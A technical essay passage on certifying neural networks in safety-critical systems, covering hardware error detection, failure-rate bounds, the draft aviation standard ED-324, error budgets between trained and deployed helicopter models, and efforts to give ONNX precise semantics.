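A theorem can allow for missed errors, as it does for rounding, if they are small enough for the safety margin to absorb. But the tolerance in Khosla's test lets a row sum be off by about 13, while a typical entry in the product is only about 21 in size, and few safety margins could cover that. Some designs deliberately ignore more. *ReaLM* (2025), for example, adapts its error detection to how well language models withstand errors, which avoids unnecessary repairs. This makes sense for average accuracy, but a theorem would need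 a proof that the ignored errors are harmless for every input.

Running two copies and comparing their results checks the whole calculation, provided healthy copies agree bit for bit. The copies need separate processors, since the Facebook core would have returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ both times. They also need protection against shared causes of failure, like the software error that shut down both of Ariane 5's units. With three copies, the system can take a majority vote and keep running. Mitra and colleagues consider that such redundancy takes too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary data centres. Meta describes a less demanding variant for training, in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen steps.

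Range checks add less overhead. They catch an activation of 10³⁸ but may miss a weight that changes from 64 to −64, because every value may stay within its usual range. The check must also reject NaN explicitly. Khosla's analysis code at first failed to count some non-finite results as detected, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

### Failure rates and worst cases

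For random flips, a useful guarantee bounds the probability of failure. Engineers count failures per billion hours of operation, and Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 for on-chip memory without error correction. Suppose the memory holding a controller's weights flips bits at that rate, independently, and the software reloads the weights every hour from a protected copy. The chance of at least one flip in an hour is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the chance of two or more is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. Without a proof about flips, one must assume that any flip could be harmful, so the bound on failure from flipped weights is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A proof that the controller tolerates any single flip (k = 1) lowers this bound to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, a factor of 40,000.

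This calculation does not apply to deliberate attacks. If only one of the 1.36 million possible flips is harmful, a random flip has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being that one, but an attacker can target it. The guarantee must therefore hold for the worst choice of bits, and k becomes an assumption about what the attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues limit the attack to one parameter because common attack tools can typically cause only a single flip. Better tools could make that assumption false even if the controller stays the same.

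Nobody chooses the errors a defective processor makes, but the errors are not independent either, because the same input can trigger the same mistake every time. The rate of one defective chip in a thousand helps estimate how many cars in a fleet are affected. For a car with a defective chip, it would be wrong to multiply small failure probabilities across runs as if the runs were independent.

A verified guard like VeriPhy's avoids much of this difficulty because it checks each command after the network has computed it. The system then stays safe however many of the network's weights and calculations are wrong, provided the hardware that handles the guard, its sensor data and the fallback works correctly.

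## Aviation rules for matching the deployed model to the trained one

Developers usually train a neural network for an aircraft on servers, using a library such as Keras. The aircraft runs a different program, often C code on a small processor. Most of the evidence that the network works comes from testing the trained version, so the manufacturer has to show that this evidence also applies to the program on board.

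A joint European and American committee has worked since 2019 on a standard that covers this step. EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for civil aviation in Europe, calls it ED-324, and SAE International, its American partner, calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE (2026) describes it as the first international standard for industrial best practice in this field.

The existing rules for aircraft software don't fit neural networks well. They assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement and judge a set of tests by how much of the code it exercises. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements in this way, and that a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input passes through all the neurons.

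### Two development phases and the description between them

Aviation engineers often draw a project as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to detailed design, and the right side goes up through testing back to the requirements. ED-324 joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers collect data, train the network and verify it. In the second, engineers implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify the result.

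The Machine Learning Model Description connects the two phases. It lists the network's operations, the connections between them and the trained weights, and leaves out anything needed only for training, such as the learning rate. Engineers in the second phase should be able to build the deployed model from this description alone.

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, propose a method for checking the second phase. As they read the draft, its main requirements are that the description unambiguously define every operation and how operations combine, and that the deployed model preserve that meaning. If both hold, engineers do not have to repeat the first phase's verification on the aircraft's computer.

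According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers can assess how faithfully the deployed model reproduces the trained one only after integrating it into the complete software or system. They also describe guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that requires an analysis of what must be reassessed for any change to the hardware or software platform.

### Limits and status of the draft

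Aviation rules assign each component a development assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would not affect safety. The first issue of ED-324 covers only levels C and D, where a failure would have major or minor effects, and the equivalent levels in air traffic control. It also covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in flight. A second issue is supposed to add other methods, such as reinforcement learning.

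*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of committee slides about the seventh draft, states that supporting hardware such as sensors, graphics processors and memory is "treated as random hardware". Safety engineers distinguish random failures, which they describe with failure rates and counter with backups, from design errors, which every copy of a component shares. The phrase presumably means that this hardware's failures count as random.

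This approach suits a memory bit flipped by a cosmic ray, but not a matrix unit that drops small terms from every sum, because the unit is working as designed and its backup would drop the same terms. Either the model's specification has to include the unit's arithmetic, or tests on the final hardware have to show that its effects are small enough. The approach is also a poor fit for defective cores that repeat the same mistake.

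The standard, ED-324, is late. An older version of the committee's EUROCAE page gave a target date of 31 December 2025, and the slides gave June 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and a public consultation followed in August and September 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in June 2027.

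Regulators are not waiting for it. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 but had not responded to the public comments by September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to work from individual applications. It has agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed product. This concern makes comparing the trained and deployed models especially important, because the comparison is one of the points where the process requires evidence about the product itself.

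### Four levels of description

Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail that an unambiguous description might need, each including the ones before it. The table applies them to the three-input neuron y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b).

| Level | What it specifies | Example for the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics | The formula over the real numbers |
| SL1 | Number formats, and what happens outside their range | All values are float32, and overflow gives infinity |
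| SL2 | The order of operations, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential | Add the first two products, then the third, then b |
| SL3 | How operations map to hardware, including rounding and the compiler's choices | Round to nearest after each multiplication and each addition |

At SL1, the result can still vary with the order of addition. An SL2 description fixes the order, but that does not always determine the result's exact bits. Some processors hold intermediate results in registers with extra precision and round them when storing them in memory. A compiler that runs out of registers stores more of these results in memory, so the same source code can round at different points.

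SL2 also assumes that every calculation breaks down into operations on two numbers. Most matrix units add several products at once, so no SL2 description fits them exactly. A developer who wants to use such a unit has to describe the unit itself at SL3.

A deployed model reaches SL3 in this scheme when its predictions are identical to the trained model's. Each higher level leaves fewer details unspecified, so the two models should differ less, but the description takes more work to write and follow.

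### The error budget

Under Valot and colleagues' definition, a deployed model preserves the trained model's semantics if it implements the description and still meets every performance requirement that the trained model met on the test data. The two models' predictions do not have to be identical. The second condition alone would allow a completely different network that scored just as well.

Suppose a network estimates a helicopter's weight in tonnes, and its largest permitted error on the test data is 0.10. The trained model's largest error is 0.07, so the implementation may add 0.03. For every test input x, with the true weight f(x), the trained model's estimate f₁(x) and the deployed model's estimate f₂(x),

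|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₂(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f(x)| ≤ 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10.

If the true weight is 5.00 tonnes and the trained model estimates 5.07, the deployed model may return anything from 5.04 to 5.10. If the trained model's error had already reached the full 0.10 tonnes allowed, the deployed model would have to reproduce its estimates exactly.

This divides the work between the training team and the implementation team. The training team needs the true weights, checks the performance requirements and calculates the remaining allowance. The implementation team needs only the description, the allowance and a list of the trained model's predictions. It runs the deployed model on the same inputs and checks that no prediction differs from the trained model's by more than the allowance.

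For classifiers, the allowance applies to the scores, so a decision is safe if the correct label's score leads by more than twice the allowance. The training team calculates the worst-case accuracy on the test data for each possible allowance and chooses the largest allowance that meets the requirement.

For the mean squared error, Valot and colleagues calculate the allowance from the trained model's bias, meaning its average error with positive and negative errors cancelling. This allowance can be too large, because rounding can increase the size of every error. For example, a model with errors of +0.1 and −0.1 on two inputs has zero bias and a mean squared error of 0.01. If the implementation changes the outputs by up to 0.01, their formula permits an increase of only 0.0001. But the errors could become +0.11 and −0.11, which would raise the mean squared error by 0.0021, to 0.0121. A safe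 formula uses the mean absolute error instead of the bias. It gives a smaller allowance, which matters in both of their industrial examples.

### Two helicopter models on an aircraft processor

One of these examples is a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. It estimates an aircraft's weight from 20 measurements at 16 points in time. The other estimates mechanical loads with three fully connected layers and ReLU. Valot and colleagues trained both in float32 with Keras. They exported the models to ONNX, generated C code and ran it on a PowerPC processor for embedded systems, with compiler optimisation turned off. They also tried other number formats on an ordinary server, using a modified version of ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files.

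For the weight model, the limit on the largest error alone would have allowed a difference of 0.44. The strictest requirement was on R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. The trained model scored 0.841 and needed at least 0.83, which allowed a difference of 0.008 by their formula. For the load model, the R² requirement allowed a difference of 0.015. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model on 4,288 test samples for weight and 2,000 for loads.

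| Deployed version | Weight model | Load model |
|---|---|---|
| float32, C code on the aircraft processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| float32, server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| float16, server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16, server | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 | 0.1 |

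In float32, the differences are more than 10,000 times smaller than the allowances, so changing the processor and generating new code had almost no effect on these samples. The number format mattered far more, as the weight model failed the test in bfloat16 and with integers of 12 bits or fewer.

The paper lists the bfloat16 and 14-bit integer versions of the load model as failing with a difference of 0.01, although its stated allowance is 0.015. If the R² formula uses the mean absolute error, the published figures give an allowance of about 0.003 for each model. Both versions of the load model then fail, but the float16 version of the weight model, which the paper lists as passing, becomes borderline. The float32 versions pass easily under either formula.

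A float64 version of the weight model differed from the trained one by 0.0000006, almost as much as the float32 versions did. The comparison measures how closely a program matches the trained model, not the exact mathematical function. The trained model has its own float32 rounding errors, so a more precise program does not necessarily match it better.

### Agreement on a dataset and proofs about every input

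Running the deployed model on the aircraft's own processor tests the exporter, the code generator, the compiler and the chip together. Few proofs about neural networks cover all of these. But the test covers only the inputs in the dataset. The definition of semantics preservation has the same limit, so even "identical" at SL3 means identical on the dataset.

Suppose someone proves that the trained model's output never exceeds 0.98, where the safety limit is 1, and tests show that the deployed model differs from the trained one by at most 0.01 on 4,288 inputs. The tests don't bound the difference on other inputs, where it could be 0.05, enough to raise the output to 1.03. Such a jump is unlikely in an honestly trained float32 network, but a supplier could hide a rounding switch like the one in the altered digit classifiers. If the 0.01 bound were proved for every permitted input, the deployed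 model's output could not exceed 0.99 and would also stay within the safety limit.

For ordinary operation, the test data can put an upper bound on how often the difference exceeds the allowance. If none of 4,288 independent samples from normal flights exceeds it, the rate is below about 0.07%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that makes one estimate per second could exceed its allowance two or three times an hour. Samples from the same flight resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with independent samples. Valot and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding a maximum probability of exceeding the allowance to the model description. They mention a sound proof of the allowance as future work.

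Murray's deviation bound could supply such a proof for the load model if the aircraft's processor fits his rounding model. Because the bound relates the deployed model directly to exact arithmetic, a proof about the real-valued network would then apply to the aircraft without having to account for Keras's rounding errors. His theory does not cover the weight model, whose recurrent layers use exponentials.

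### Why ONNX is not a complete description

An ONNX file contains a network's operations, connections and weights, and most training libraries can export one, so it is a natural candidate for the model description. Valot and colleagues use it as one but find that it meets even SL0 only approximately. It does not meet SL1 because it records number formats without defining what happens when a result does not fit its format.

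Some of ONNX's definitions are imprecise even as mathematics. Cordeiro and colleagues quote the documentation's entire description of convolution, the main operation in many image networks: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.) This description fits two different operations. Mathematical convolution reverses the filter before sliding it along the input, while machine-learning libraries usually don't reverse it. With the input (3, 4, 5) and the filter (1, 2), the first gives (10, 13) and the second gives (11, 14). For details of other operations, the documentation refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, so the meaning of an ONNX file depends partly on software that can change.

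Valot and colleagues always had to adapt the ONNX description of a model before generating code, because the code generators they tried did not support everything in the exported models. None of the generators supported the recurrent layers of the weight model, which they rebuilt by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. They warn that it is unclear whether a converted model is equivalent to the original unless the conversion tool is qualified, there is enough experience with the tool in service, or both versions are reviewed.

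ONNX also changes from release to release. Roy and colleagues therefore define their query language, VNN-LIB 2.0, in terms of a "network theory", a list of everything a model format must define, such as its number types and the function each model computes. Each version of ONNX can have its own definitions without changing the query language, but Roy and colleagues leave someone else to write them.

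*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) proposes extending NNEF, an exchange format that competes with ONNX, so that a model description can also record how a program divides the work among parallel processors. This would specify some of the details at SL2 and SL3 that ONNX leaves to the software.

### A safe version of ONNX

The SONNX working group, formed in 2024, is trying to write the missing definitions for a subset of ONNX. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the Portuguese company Critical Software. *DATE's SONNX*, the abstract of a conference talk by Eric Jenn of the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, describes the aim as meeting industrial safety requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard. In May 2026, Roy and colleagues noted that the group had not announced a release date.

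The group's members have already specified some operations in the verification platform Why3. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code that accompanies a 2026 paper, handles each operation in four steps:

1. An informal document explains the operation in words, in mathematics and with examples, and lists any restrictions on its inputs.
2. An abstract Why3 specification defines the mathematical result.
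3. A concrete Why3 program computes it with the kind of arrays that C uses, and a proof shows that the program refines the abstract specification, meaning that it does what the specification requires.
4. Why3 translates the concrete program into C.

In the abstract specification of matrix addition, each entry of the result is the sum of the two corresponding entries. The C program stores a matrix as one list, row after row. In a matrix with four columns, the entry in row 1 and column 2, counting from zero, is at position 1 · 4 + 2 = 6. The refinement proof must show that the loop reads and writes the right positions and stays inside the arrays. Indexing mistakes can produce errors too large for any rounding allowance to cover.

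Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes a second paper, which covers whole ONNX graphs. The paper's abstract semantics is non-deterministic, and its concrete implementation is provably deterministic and correct. Presumably, the abstract semantics leaves open the order in which nodes are computed. If two branches of a network meet in an addition, for example, a program can compute either branch first.

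The project's overview does not specify whether the proofs model rounding, though the abstract level defines mathematical results and the library includes a floating-point type. A program that rounds cannot exactly refine a specification over the real numbers. The proofs could use floating-point operations at both levels, which requires fixing the order of additions in sums, or they could allow the concrete result to differ from the real one by a proved amount. If they instead treat floating-point values as real numbers, they verify the structure of the C code but do not account for its rounding errors.

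Users also have to trust the translation from Why3 to C. A project at HASLab, a Portuguese software research laboratory, reduces the need for this trust by checking the generated C code with another verifier, Frama-C. One of the checks is that the code never reads outside an array.

Critical Software proposes using the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. This would give every manufacturer the same starting point, whatever library it used for training. But a faster implementation may add numbers in a different order, so the comparison still needs a tolerance, which the error budget can provide.

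### Identical bits or a bounded difference

Valot and colleagues present their method as an alternative to two more demanding approaches.

| Approach | What the engineers need | What carries over | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all the verification on the aircraft's computer | The true values and every performance test | Nothing has to, since all the evidence is new | Repeated work, and corrections if a test fails |
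| Reproduce the trained model bit for bit | Every numerical detail of the training software | All test results on the compared inputs | Reverse engineering that applies to only one software version |
| Keep the difference below a limit | The trained model's predictions and the limit | The performance requirements on the test data | Spare accuracy in the trained model |

If the deployed program must replicate the trained one exactly, any difference between their outputs indicates a fault, as with language model servers. If engineers can prove that both programs perform the same operations with the same rounding, the outputs match for every input, and any property proved about the trained program also holds for the deployed one. But a proof about the real-valued network still needs an allowance for rounding, because the deployed program reproduces the trained program's rounding errors.

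Gabreau, Teulieres and colleagues studied exact replication for the ACAS Xu networks in 2024. Valot and colleagues report that exact replication proved costly there because so many components affect how a trained model runs. The aircraft's processor may also lack an operation that the training machine used, and emulating it in software would be slower.

Allowing a bounded difference lets engineers change the compiler, the order of addition or even the number format, and then compare the new version with the same stored predictions. The bound must suit how the aircraft uses the output. A weight estimate that is off by 0.003 may be harmless, but the same difference in a controller's command can accumulate over a flight unless an invariant limits its effect. DATE's *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, the programme of a 2026 workshop, includes a talk by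 David Defour whose title describes determinism as optional but predictability as essential. A proved bound for every input would provide that kind of predictability without requiring identical bits.

A manufacturer could also combine the two approaches. The 16-bit integer versions of both helicopter models stayed within the stricter allowance of about 0.003 on the test data. If the model description specified such a version completely, including its activation functions and how it handles overflow, engineers could apply the error budget only to the difference between the trained model and the integer version. They could then require the software on the aircraft to match the integer version bit for bit, which is much easier with integers because the order of addition no longer matters. If the aircraft later received a different processor, the engineers would only have to show that it reproduces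 the integer version.
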